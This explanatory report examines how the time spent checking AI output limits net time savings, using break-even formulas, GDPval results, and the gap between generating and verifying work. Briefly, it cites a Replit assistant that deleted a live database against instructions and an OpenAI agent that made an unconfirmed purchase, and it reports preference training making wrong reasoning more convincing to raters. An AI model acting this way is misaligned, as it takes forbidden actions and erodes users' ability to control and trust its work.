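# When checking AI output takes longer than doing the work: the cost of verification and the spread of time savings

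## What has to be checked when an AI tool does the work

Generative AI tools produce text, computer code, images or analyses from a written request. People use them at work to write reports, summarise documents, answer questions and build software, and the tools often do in minutes what would take a person hours. They also make mistakes, and a wrong output can look just like a correct one, so someone has to read the output, decide whether it is good enough to use, and fix it if it is not. Checking cost, which some researchers call verification cost, is the time a person spends deciding whether the output is good enough, excluding any time spent fixing it.

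For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*, a version of the company's Claude model interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries about what they wanted and feared from AI. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the concern they raised most often was unreliability, including the checking it makes necessary. Karen Feigh, an engineer at Georgia Tech who studies how people work with automated systems, describes an executive assistant who drafts itineraries and briefings with AI and now sets aside time to check them. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Feigh argues that productivity should be judged by whether the person and the tool together produce trustworthy work with less total time and effort, rather than by how fast the first version is produced.

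### One briefing, written twice

Suppose an official has to write a two-page briefing on hospital waiting times, with a dozen figures and a list of sources. If she does it by hand, she finds the sources, reads them, copies out the figures, decides what her reader needs to know, writes the text, rereads it and signs it off. She does much of the checking along the way. She took each waiting time from its table herself, so she knows which year and which hospitals it covers. She can still make mistakes, and a fair comparison has to count the errors in work done by hand too.

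The user starts by giving the AI tool an instruction that specifies the question, the reader, the length and the sources to use. A few minutes later, the tool returns a first draft, which here means anything it produces for checking, such as text, code, an analysis or a finished-looking file. The user can learn little from how finished the draft looks. Fahn and Li point out that length, polish and coherence used to be rough signs that someone had put effort into a memo, but AI has made all three easy to produce.

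The user now has to check the figures, and a wrong figure rarely looks wrong. In an experiment reported in *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) planted several kinds of errors in short briefs about company accounts: a number from an earlier period, a year-to-date total in place of the quarter's total, another company's figure, two swapped digits, and a ratio with the wrong numerator. Each of these errors produces a plausible number, so the only way to catch most of them is to compare the brief with its source.

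Checking a citation means confirming that the source exists and that it supports the sentence citing it. The first check takes seconds, but the second takes longer because it requires reading at least part of the source. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, measured the two separately. Almost every citation pointed to a real record, but a language model given each record's title and abstract classified 15.9% of the real citations as not supporting their claims. That percentage is an estimate because it depends on an automated judge.

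The person checking a draft also has to look for what it leaves out. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) gave seven research agents the same search task, on how a heart-muscle protein binds calcium, and compared the results with 19 references that experts had chosen. Five of the agents invented no citations, but even the best one missed about half of the experts' references. Someone could confirm every line of such a report without discovering that anything was missing.

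If the official finds a fault, she repairs it by hand or asks the tool for another version, which she must also check. Then she signs off. An escaped error is a fault that she misses and that somebody discovers, or that does harm, later. Rework is the time people spend repairing an output, or its consequences, after someone has first accepted it. For example, in October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte Australia apologised for a A$440,000 government report that contained several AI-generated errors. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, mention the case alongside their survey, in which 66% of employees who use AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. The figure counts everyone who has ever done this, so it gives little indication of how often they do it.

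How often the official will find a fault depends on the error rate, which is the share of first drafts with at least one fault that matters for the task. This rate varies with both the tool and the kind of task. In Lijo's experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5, a late-2026 model, wrote 140 of the simple accounting briefs with no errors of its own, so the only faults were the ones Lijo had planted. The official cannot assume the same error rate for a briefing that draws on scattered sources and requires judgement.

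### What counts as time saved

Net time saved is the time the task takes by hand minus all the human time spent on prompting, checking, repair and rework when using AI. Rework causes most of the trouble because it may come weeks later and fall to somebody else. In a thought experiment by Lijo, two analysts use the same model for a one-page brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other only reads the draft, is satisfied with it and finishes in six minutes.

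On what Lijo calls the stopwatch view, the second analyst did better, saving 84 minutes to the careful analyst's 56. Lijo prefers a ledger view, which follows the brief until someone uses it and counts the errors it carries. The second analyst's extra 28 minutes of savings came with two wrong figures. If those errors later took up more than 28 minutes of anyone's time, the careful analyst did better. If they took up more than 84, the second analyst would have done better to write the brief by hand. *AI Debt* similarly compares unchecked output to a loan, with a principal and an interest rate, that is often repaid by someone other than the borrower.

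An AI tool can also shift a worker's time from drafting to checking. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) timed a German expert witness who assesses damaged medical devices for insurers and courts. He completed three assessments with an AI drafting system and three without it. With the system, writing took 50% less time and document research 33% less, but his final review took twice as long, even though the system had automatic checks. In separate tests, those checks caught 83% of planted false values, such as dates and identifiers, and 72% of false statements.

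He was able to save 30% of his time overall because review had been a small part of the job, at most about 13% when calculated from the published percentages. If review had taken a third of his time by hand, doubling it would have cancelled the whole saving. The trial is useful for showing how the time was spent, but three assessments each way by one person is thin evidence, and the trial did not count the faults left in the finished reports.

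### A rule of thumb, and two claims

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a rule of thumb from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, that a tool that makes mistakes is still worth using when checking its output takes less time than doing the job by hand. Narayanan's example is shopping for a product that meets a list of specifications. Finding one may mean looking through dozens of products, while checking the tool's suggestion means reading one product page against the list.

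The rule does not apply to the many uses where errors do not matter. Narayanan mentions asking a tool to suggest or critique ideas. If the official asks for ten angles on waiting times and seven are useless, she ignores those seven and loses a minute. But once she turns one of the angles into a sentence with a figure in it, the figure has to be right.

Narayanan had held a version of this view since December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator*, he and Sayash Kapoor argued that such a tool could be useful for some tasks even though it cannot tell true from false. These included tasks whose answers are easy to check and tasks where truth is irrelevant, such as writing fiction. They added translation because the training text itself contains a source of truth for it. Debugging help also qualified, since a programmer can usually confirm a bug quickly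 once someone points it out, but they thought it unclear whether checking newly generated code would be any faster than writing it.

The rule works well as a quick test, but it compares only the time spent checking with the time needed to do the job by hand. The official also spends time writing the instruction and repairing the output. If checking takes fifty minutes and the whole job by hand takes ninety, the tool passes Narayanan's test. But if prompting and repairs add another forty-five minutes, using the tool takes ninety-five minutes, which is longer than working by hand. Bowman (2026), in *Against Vibes*, proposes a fuller version that considers the effort of instructing the model, the effort of verifying its output, and how far the task is about the finished product rather than the process of making it. The process matters for the official if the minister is going to question her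 about the briefing, because she would have learned the answers by reading the sources.

The rule rests on the general claim that the time an AI tool saves depends on how long people take to check its output for errors and correct them. This is the first of two claims that need testing. If it is right, there is a break-even point, a level of accuracy or checking time at which the net time saved is zero, and a tool can write excellent drafts and still take more time than it saves.

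The second claim is that rare but serious failures can cause a net loss of time even when most tasks go faster. If ninety-nine briefings save half an hour each and the hundredth causes sixty hours of rework, the tool has lost time overall, although almost everyone who used it had a good experience.

The second claim does not follow from the first, although both are about errors that take up time. If every task needed the same twenty minutes of checking and nothing ever went badly wrong, the time saved would still depend on those twenty minutes, as the first claim says, but there would be no rare failures to affect it. If checking took almost no time but one fault in a thousand got past every check and took a month to undo, the second claim could still be true. The second claim is about how unevenly lost time is spread across tasks, which has to be measured separately from how long checking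 takes.

In a distribution of task times, the tail consists of the rare tasks that take much longer than most. Variance measures how spread out the times are, as the average squared distance from their mean. An edge case is an uncommon task or input on which the tool behaves differently than usual, which can put the task in the tail. Uneven reliability, often called jagged intelligence, means the tool does well on some tasks and poorly on others that look similar, so a user has trouble telling beforehand which kind a given task will be.

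Rabanser and colleagues make a related complaint about how developers test AI systems. The usual score is an average success rate, which doesn't show whether a system fails predictably on certain tasks or at random, or whether a failure was a formatting slip or a deleted file. Rabanser and colleagues left safety violations out of their own overall reliability score and reported them separately, because an average would make a system that behaves well 99% of the time look fine even if it does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

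### Responsibility without authority

These problems predate generative AI. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) discussed how automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator rather than eliminate them. Two years later, David Woods's *Cognitive Technologies* examined computer programs that recommend solutions to experts, such as a diagnosis to a doctor. That generation of software has nearly vanished, but our official works in the same arrangement Woods described.

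In that arrangement, the person gathers data for the machine, the machine solves the problem, and the person filters out its bad answers. The person remains responsible for the outcome, whereas Woods noted that people who refer a problem to a human specialist generally hand over responsibility along with authority. The person also formally has the authority to overrule the machine, but Woods doubted that this amounted to much in practice, since the only real options were to accept or reject its answer. He warned of a double bind in which some users would find grounds to reject everything, while others would stop exercising judgement because the consequences of wrongly overruling the machine would be too serious for them.

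Woods also asked how a person is supposed to do the filtering. One plausible strategy, he wrote, is to solve the problem oneself and compare the answers. This may be an excellent check, but it takes longer than working without the tool, because the person does the whole job by hand and then has to compare the results. He quoted an account of integrated-circuit designers whose layout software did all of a job except for five wires. The engineer who had to finish it did not know why the program had put things where it had, and had to rethink the problem from the beginning. Someone repairing one paragraph of a long AI-written report can face the same problem.

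### From single answers to long runs

There is more to filter now than in 1985, or even in 2022. The first version of ChatGPT answered one question at a time, and a person could read the answer in a minute, but even that overwhelmed people who had to check answers in bulk. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, received thousands of incorrect AI-written answers after ChatGPT came out. They were in the right style, so experts had to vet them, and within a week the company banned AI-written answers.

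By late 2026 much of the work goes to agents, which take a goal and pursue it through many steps, searching, running code, editing files and using other software, sometimes for hours without a person stepping in. They hand over far more output to check. In the study of research agents, one system's reports averaged about 10,000 words, roughly twice the length of those from two leading general-purpose models, and one ran to 14,441. The official wanted two pages. The mismatch is greater in software. Murray notes in *Seeing real value from AI* that an AI tool can generate thousands of lines of code in minutes, while people try to review them line by line.

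Longer output is also more likely to contain an error, even if the tool is equally accurate on each figure. If each figure had a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a draft with a dozen figures would have about an 11% chance of containing at least one error, and a draft with a hundred figures about a 63% chance.

More output does not always require more checking. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) sorts tasks by how new they are and how far a computer can check the result. For a routine bug fix with good automatic tests, the human effort stays roughly constant however large the job is. For a standard report, which no program can fully check, a person has to review what the agent produces, and the effort grows in proportion to the size of the task, as it would for a briefing.

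Agents also differ from chatbots because they can take actions. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The official can check her briefing before she uses it, and a wrong figure does no harm until she signs. Nobody had a chance to check the Replit assistant's work before it deleted the database. Someone who reads an agent's account afterwards may notice the fault immediately, but the time spent from then on is rework.

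## The arithmetic of net time saved on one task

A person who gives a task to an AI tool spends time writing the prompt and checking the draft, whether or not the draft is usable. She gets that time back only if she can use the draft. From this we can work out how accurate a tool has to be to save any time.

### Trying once

Suppose she asks the tool once, checks the draft, and does the whole task by hand if the draft is unusable. Let H be the time the task takes by hand, W the time she spends writing the prompt, C the time she spends checking, and p the chance that the draft is usable. She always spends W + C. She also spends H whenever the draft fails, which happens with probability 1 − p. Her expected time, meaning the average over many such tasks, is

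W + C + (1 − p)H

The expected net time saved is pH − W − C. The tool saves time on average when p is greater than the break-even value, (W + C)/H.

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, and using the tool takes 5 minutes of prompting and 10 minutes of checking. The tool has to succeed more than 15/60, or 25%, of the time to save time on average. A tool that fails on more than half its attempts can therefore still be worth using, and one that succeeds 80% of the time saves an average of 33 minutes per task. If checking takes 40 minutes instead, the required success rate rises to 45/60, or 75%, and the tool that succeeds 80% of the time saves only 3 minutes, even though its drafts are just as good. If checking took more than 55 minutes, even a tool that was always right would lose time.

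When prompting takes no time and every draft is usable, this formula reduces to Narayanan's rule of thumb that checking should take less time than doing the job. If checking takes at least as long as the job, the tool cannot save time, however accurate it is.

The formula can understate the time a tool saves, because it treats a failed draft as worthless when the person can often repair it. If a repair takes R minutes, the expected time becomes W + C + (1 − p)R. In the example with 40 minutes of checking, a repair time of 20 minutes lowers the required accuracy from 75% to 25%. But a repair isn't always quicker than starting again. For Woods's circuit designers, who had to rethink a whole layout to place five wires, R was close to H.

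### Retrying until the draft is right

Many people respond to a bad draft by changing the prompt and trying again. The programmer Glyph Lefkowitz gives a formula for this in *The Futzing Fraction* (2025), named after the American slang for fiddling with something to little effect. If every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, the average number of attempts is 1/p, so a tool that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average and one that succeeds a fifth of the time needs five. Multiplying the cost of one attempt by 1/p and dividing by the time the task takes by hand gives

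(W + I + C + E)/(pH)

W, C and H mean the same as before, except that W and C are now counted per attempt. I is the time the tool takes to produce one answer. E is the price of one answer, converted into the human time the same money would buy. Lefkowitz sets a demanding standard for p, requiring output good enough to finish the task without another prompt. The tool saves time if the result is below 1 and wastes time if it is above 1.

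Lefkowitz then gives an example meant to be absurdly generous to the tool. The task takes 45 minutes by hand. Writing a prompt takes 5 minutes, the tool answers in 1 minute, checking takes 5 minutes, and each answer costs the equivalent of about one second of human time, so one attempt takes about 11 minutes. The fraction is 0.49 with two attempts, 0.73 with three, and 0.98 with four, at which point almost all the benefit is gone. With five attempts it is 1.22, because the person has spent about 55 minutes on a 45-minute task.

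Setting the fraction equal to 1 gives a break-even accuracy of (W + I + C + E)/H. Apart from the two added terms, this is the same as the break-even point for trying once, because each attempt takes the same time and has the same chance p of saving the person H. If an attempt saves time on average, she should try again after a failure. If it loses time on average, retrying loses more. For the 60-minute task with 10 minutes of checking and a tool that succeeds half the time, trying once takes 45 minutes on average and retrying takes 30. With 40 minutes of checking, trying once takes 75 minutes and retrying takes 90.

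The chance of success may not stay the same after a failed draft, though, because failure is often a sign that the tool can't do that particular task. Suppose a tool succeeds 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. Half of all first drafts are usable, which suggests two attempts per task, but the true average is about 5.6 because the hard tasks take an average of ten attempts each. In Lefkowitz's example, this would raise the fraction from 0.49 to 1.36. He accounts for this in a footnote by defining p as an average over repeated use, so a tool that usually needs four prompts has a p of 25% even if the odds change between attempts. This works if someone has counted the attempts, but a success rate for first drafts, which is what most benchmarks report, will underestimate how many are needed. Giving up on hard tasks early also reduces the time lost, and Lefkowitz,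 who compares repeated prompting to playing a slot machine, suggests setting a time budget before starting.

Both formulas also assume that the person always recognises a bad draft. Suppose half of all drafts are usable and her check catches nine in ten of the bad ones. If she tries once, she accepts a bad draft on 5% of tasks. If she retries until she accepts something, this rises to about 9%, because each new attempt gives her another chance to miss a fault.

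Lefkowitz counts the wait, I, as human time because he pictures someone sitting at the screen until the answer arrives. That hardly matters when the answer takes a minute, but an agent may run for an hour in the background while its user does something else. With hour-long runs, two attempts at the 45-minute task would give a fraction of 3.1 if all the waiting counted and 0.44 if none of it did. Net time saved measures human time, so it should include only L, the part of the wait that the person can't use for anything else. Lijo prefers to report the tool's price in a separate column, because the dollar value of a minute depends on who is paying.

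### What GDPval measured

OpenAI applied both policies to professional work in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which collected 1,320 tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the work an expert produced in response. For 220 of these tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared the models' work with the human expert's without knowing which was which. The share of comparisons a model won serves as p.

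The experts who wrote the tasks reported that the work had taken them 404 minutes on average, and other reviewers checked these reports. For checking, monitoring software recorded how long graders took the first time they graded a task, which averaged 109 minutes. The results for four OpenAI models are below. A number above 1 means that the work goes faster with the model than without it.

| Model | Win rate | Model's running time only | Try once, then redo by hand | Retry until satisfactory |
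|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that the best models could do these tasks about a hundred times faster than experts, but noted that the figure counts only the model's running time. When an expert reviews GPT-5's work and redoes what fails, the task takes about 360 minutes instead of 404, a saving of about 44 minutes. With unlimited retries, it takes about 291 minutes.

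The break-even win rate with these numbers is about 28%, because reviewing a draft takes a little over a quarter as long as doing the task. o4-mini's win rate is just above that. GPT-4o's is well below it, so an expert who tried GPT-4o once would lose an hour, and one who kept retrying would take more than twice as long as an expert working without it.

Several of the inputs to these ratios are doubtful. The 109 minutes is the time graders took to compare pieces of work, often on a task they had never seen. An expert checking a draft of her own task would already know the background but, unlike a grader, would also have to sign the result. The completion time is uncertain too, because a summary table in the same paper gives a mean of 9.49 hours for the 220 tasks, rather than 404 minutes. With that figure, GPT-5's ratios would be about 1.24 and 1.96.

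The published ratios also make the savings look too large because they multiply the average failure rate by the average completion time. The models won most often on tasks of under two hours and less often as tasks got longer, so failures were more common on the tasks that take longest to redo.

The assumption that a losing draft has to be redone from scratch, by contrast, understates the time saved. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to rate GPT-5's losing drafts, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If an expert had redone only the drafts in those two categories and used the rest, she would have redone about 18% of all drafts instead of 61%, and the ratio for one try would have been about 2.2. Some of the failures also sound quick to fix. In the conference version of the paper, Patwardhan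 and colleagues report broken formatting in about 5% of GPT-5's drafts and factual errors in about 2%.

Lijo doesn't choose a single repair time. If repairing a failed draft takes anywhere from no time to as long as redoing the task, the ratio for GPT-5 lies between 1.12 and 3.56. The upper limit is 404 minutes divided by the time needed to generate and review one draft, so it doesn't depend on the quality of the drafts. Lijo notes that this is a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get.

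Patwardhan and colleagues leave out several other factors. Their formula has no term for W, the time spent writing the prompt, although the requests in GDPval are unusually complete. When the researchers cut them to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. A real user would have to supply those details or accept a lower p. The researchers also point out some omissions that favour the human. They don't count the time someone would spend reviewing an expert's work, or the chance that it too is unsatisfactory. And they treat each retry as no better than the last, although a person who has seen one bad draft can write a better prompt and will probably check the next draft faster.

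### Newer models

All four models are now out of date. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 beat or tied with the experts in 70.9% of comparisons and won outright in 49.8%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports a combined win and tie rate of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Neither announcement gives a new estimate of review time or of the time saved when review is included.

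The old formula gives a rough idea of what these scores could mean. Suppose that a tie counts as usable, that the task still takes 404 minutes by hand and 109 minutes to review, and that the expert can do other work while the model runs. The expert's time would then fall to about 355 minutes with GPT-5, 227 with GPT-5.2 (1.8 times as fast as working by hand) and 170 with GPT-5.5 (2.4 times as fast). If only outright wins counted as usable, the expert would be 1.3 times as fast with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also takes longer to run than GPT-5. OpenAI puts its speed at a little over 11 times that of an expert, or up to 37 minutes per task, compared with about 4.5 minutes for GPT-5. If the expert had to wait for GPT-5.2 to finish, the speedup with ties counted would fall from 1.8 to about 1.5 times.

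On these assumptions, review makes up 31% of the expert's remaining time with GPT-5 and 64% with GPT-5.5. Even with a perfect model, the expert would be only 3.7 times as fast as when working by hand, so most of the time left to save is in the checking. These figures can't be fully updated, because OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports Elo scores, which rate models relative to each other, instead of comparing them with human experts.

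When a person tries the AI only once, each extra minute of checking reduces the time saved by a minute. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor at the University of Pennsylvania, applies the same reasoning to GDPval in *Management as AI superpower*. He assumes a seven-hour task, a 72% chance of success and an hour of evaluation, and concludes that trying the AI first would save three hours on average. The formula gives about four hours before subtracting prompting time. Three hours would be right if prompting took another hour, or if the review took the 109 minutes that the GDPval graders needed.

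### Adding the errors that get through

So far, the time count has stopped when the person accepts the draft. To include what happens afterwards, let e be the share of finished tasks that contain an escaped error, and K the average rework that each one causes, whoever does it. Since checks can now fail, p has to mean the chance that the person accepts the draft, rightly or wrongly. The general formula for the expected human time on a task, with one attempt, is then

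W + L + C + (1 − p)R + eK

where R equals H if she redoes failed drafts from scratch. Since work done by hand contains errors too, what counts is the number of extra escaped errors, which can be negative if the tool catches mistakes that the person would have made.

A missed fault adds K to the total later, but it also raises p, which saves the time the person would have spent on repairs.

In the earlier example of a 60-minute task with 5 minutes of prompting and 10 of checking, the person accepts 80% of drafts and saves 33 minutes on average. If using the tool lets through two extra errors per hundred tasks, and each takes ten hours to fix, rework adds 12 minutes per task and the saving falls to 21 minutes. The saving disappears if each error takes 27.5 hours to fix. Lijo calls this threshold the break-even defect cost, which is the time saved per task divided by the number of extra escaped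 errors per task. Readers can use it to judge a tool by how long an error would take them to fix, without relying on a researcher's guess. The terms C and e aren't independent, since a person can usually reduce e by checking for longer.

Lijo could calculate this threshold for only one of the published experiments, in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly and gave it to management consultants. Consultants with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes on average, and those without GPT-4 took 37.7. But only 60.0% of the GPT-4 users got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of the others. Dividing the 11.5 minutes saved by the extra 0.245 wrong answers per task gives a threshold of about 47 minutes, so using GPT-4 on this task was worthwhile only if someone could find and undo a wrong answer in less time.

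Most published estimates leave out the eK term because it is hard to measure. A timed experiment normally ends when the participant hands in the work, before any escaped error is discovered. To estimate e, researchers would have to audit the finished work from both groups without knowing which group had used AI. Many studies record a grade or a quality score instead, and an 18% rise in a score doesn't show how many reports contained a wrong figure. Rare errors also require large samples. If one task in a hundred contains an extra escaped error, there will be only two or three in an experiment with 250 tasks. K also varies so much between uses that any single value would be arbitrary, since the same wrong number might take a minute to deal with in an internal note and weeks in a published report.

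Lefkowitz runs into the same difficulty. He describes a junior programmer who believes a wrong answer from an AI tool, builds on it, and then takes a confused question to a senior colleague, who has to work out the misunderstanding. He counts all this time as part of C, and counts it double once two people are involved. He includes no term for errors that go unnoticed and do damage elsewhere, saying that such effects are harder to capture in a simple model.

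Patwardhan and colleagues likewise say that their analysis doesn't capture the cost of catastrophic mistakes, but their ratings allow a rough estimate of how much such mistakes could reduce the time saved. Experts judged that about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts, or just under 2% of all its drafts, would be catastrophic if used, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. If review missed all of them, the average saving of 44 minutes per task would disappear once each caused more than about 47 hours of rework, even after counting the time saved by not redoing those drafts at review. If review caught nine in ten, the threshold would be about 400 hours. GDPval has no data on how many a reviewer would catch.

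## Why checking can cost more than producing

An AI tool writes a draft so quickly that almost any check takes longer than producing it. Narayanan's rule depends on whether checking takes less time than doing the work by hand. Many people expect it to, because recognising a right answer usually seems easier than finding one.

### Problems with a short test

Solving a hard sudoku may involve trying and abandoning many numbers, but checking the finished grid only requires confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9. Similarly, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, while checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. For very large numbers, the gap between factorising and checking is so wide that internet security depends on it, as *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) explains. The article concludes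 that an unreliable AI tool is acceptable if checking a solution is far easier than generating one.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems take far longer to solve than to check, though nobody has proved it.

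Each of these problems has a short, complete test, one that passes every right answer and no wrong ones. A short test that isn't complete is much less useful. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give the example of a calculator that returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15. The right answer is 127, so checking only the last digit would miss the error, though it would catch 138.

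Some AI output can be checked completely. In July 2026, Anthropic's Fable model helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. According to *Verification Is the Real Capability* (2026), the counterexample fits in a tweet, and confirming it takes two calculations. One shows that the formulas meet the conjecture's condition, and the other shows that different inputs give the same output, so nothing can undo them. A reader can do both without knowing how anyone found the formulas.

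The AI researcher Jason Wei calls the gap between solving and checking the asymmetry of verification. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, he notes that checking isn't always quicker. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and checking someone else's data-processing program takes about as long as writing one. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

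Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of automatic tests replaces much of the tedious reading of code. Proof checkers, programs that confirm each step of a formal proof, do something similar for mathematics. Preparation takes time too, so it saves time overall only if it is used enough. If writing a set of tests takes three hours and cuts each check from 40 minutes to 10, it takes six checks to recover the time spent writing them.

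He is mainly interested in how companies train AI. He argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, because training depends on scoring many attempts. If he is right, AI tools will become most accurate on the tasks that are easiest to check, and people will spend most of their checking time on the rest.

Wei's example of a site like Instagram is less convincing. He writes that such a site takes a team of engineers years to build, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works properly. A layperson can see that photos load and comments appear, but not whether a stranger can read her private messages.

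### When the test has to cover everything

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that people overgeneralize from NP when they conclude that checking is easier than solving. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it shows at most that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy. His counterexample is determining whether a program eventually stops. It is trivial to write a program that stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no general method can tell for every program whether it stops.

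Nobody has to accept a baffling program. Someone who asked for a program that stops can ask for a simpler one, or for one that comes with a proof. Our official can likewise refuse any briefing that doesn't give a page number for each figure. Wentworth finds this much less reassuring when the producer may be trying to fool the checker, or when the check has to cover every possible case. He thinks secure software is easier to write than to verify, and that reviewing a scientific paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake.

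His critics reply that people can usually confirm a flaw quickly once somebody has pointed it out, so AI tools could help by pointing flaws out. That is an advantage, but confirming one flaw doesn't show that there are no others.

Factorisation is a simpler example of the same problem. Someone who multiplies the primes 83 and 97 knows that the result, 8,051, is the product of exactly two primes, but someone who receives only 8,051 has to factorise it to find that out. If the producer also supplies the two factors, the check is quick.

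Wei is optimistic about cases where the answer carries its own evidence or somebody has already built a good test. Wentworth's argument applies when the work must have no security holes, wrong figures or important omissions. A briefing on waiting times involves both kinds of check. If the draft gives the page number, the official can confirm a figure against its table in a minute or two, but page numbers can't show her whether the draft includes everything the minister needs.

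### What makes a draft slow to check

Feigh uses "verification burden" to mean the cost of checking plus the mental energy it takes. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) uses the same term and adds "verification bottleneck" for the point at which checking, rather than writing, limits how much an organisation can produce.

Much of the work of checking comes from what the checker doesn't know. When the official writes the briefing herself, she learns the material as she writes. If she receives a finished draft, she has to learn as much of the material as the check requires. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) calls this a reconstruction cost and points out that the author structures an argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If adding page references takes the official fifteen minutes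 and saves six readers ten minutes each, her department saves forty-five minutes overall.

When an AI tool writes a draft, there may be nobody who knows the material and can answer questions about it, as a colleague who wrote it could. The tool's answers to questions need checking too. Feigh cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies, which found that people remember what they produced far better than what they only read. This suggests that someone who checks drafts all year will learn less about the subject than someone who writes them, although memory experiments can't show how many minutes that adds to a check. The problem is worse when people use the tool for work outside their own field. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) warns that more capable models may lead researchers to do this.

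The checker also doesn't know where the errors are, or whether there are any. Suppose a draft makes 40 statements that each take two minutes to check, and one of them is wrong. If someone tells the checker which one, she can confirm the error in two minutes. If she knows only that there is exactly one, she will need about 41 minutes on average to find it. Usually she doesn't know how many there are, so she needs the full 80 minutes, even if the draft is perfect. *Managing Verification Debt* makes the same point about research, where reading the original sources or reproducing a result is slow even if the AI's contribution is sound.

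She also doesn't know what form an error will take. Feigh compares this to airport security, where screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones because they come to assume that rare threats aren't there.

Omissions are harder still to catch, because nothing on the page shows them. To notice that a briefing ignores a recent change in the law, the official needs her own idea of what it should contain, which usually means reading the sources or repeating the search. Shortcuts that help her check the statements in a draft can make omissions easier to miss. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people assessed material faster with retrieved passages than by searching the full text, but were more likely to miss key information.

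Readers can often tell where a human draft needs closer checking because the writing is clumsy there, but they can't do this when AI writing is fluent throughout. Feigh likens an AI tool to a fast, polished intern who delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice. She also cites research showing that people find material more credible when it is easy to read.

Training may also make wrong answers harder to catch. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studied a small language model's answers to grade-school maths problems, using other AI models as raters. Raters who had accepted a wrong answer when they saw it alone were then shown the reasoning behind it. At an early stage of the model's training, they rejected 72% of these answers after reading the reasoning. After a further stage, which trained the model towards responses that raters prefer, they rejected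 only 60%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this stage made all the reasoning more fluent, including the reasoning behind wrong answers.

Finally, checkers have trouble knowing when to stop. Feigh notes that people generally know when something they are making is done, or at least good enough. A checker who has found two errors can't tell whether there is a third. Each error she finds also starts another round of correction and rechecking, and Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake when the fix took more work. If she finds nothing, the time can feel wasted, and Feigh argues that people gradually become less vigilant when a tool is usually right.

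Being responsible for the result can add to the work of checking it. A software practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) reported working harder with AI than before, because they were accountable for the result and had to go through it line by line.

The studies Feigh cites give good reasons to expect that checking is difficult, but how long it takes depends on the task. Several of the studies predate generative AI. Feigh says they don't establish a universal verification "tax", and she doesn't claim that checking always cancels the benefit.

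### Five tasks compared

The table compares a full check with doing the work by hand for five common tasks. An architectural decision is a choice about how the parts of a software system fit together, such as whether they share one database.

| Task | What a full check requires | Is it shorter than the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Code with good tests | Running the tests and confirming that they cover everything the code has to do | Usually much shorter, if the tests already exist |
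| Product search | Reading one product page against the list of requirements | Much shorter, unless the product also has to be the cheapest or best |
| Summary of a long file | Comparing each statement with the file, then reading the file for omissions | Only a little, because reading the file is most of the work |
| Literature review | Reading the cited sources, then searching for others that the review missed | Often not, although checking the citations alone is |
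| Architectural decision | Working through the alternatives and predicting how each would cope as the system grows | Rarely, and some of the answer comes only after years of use |

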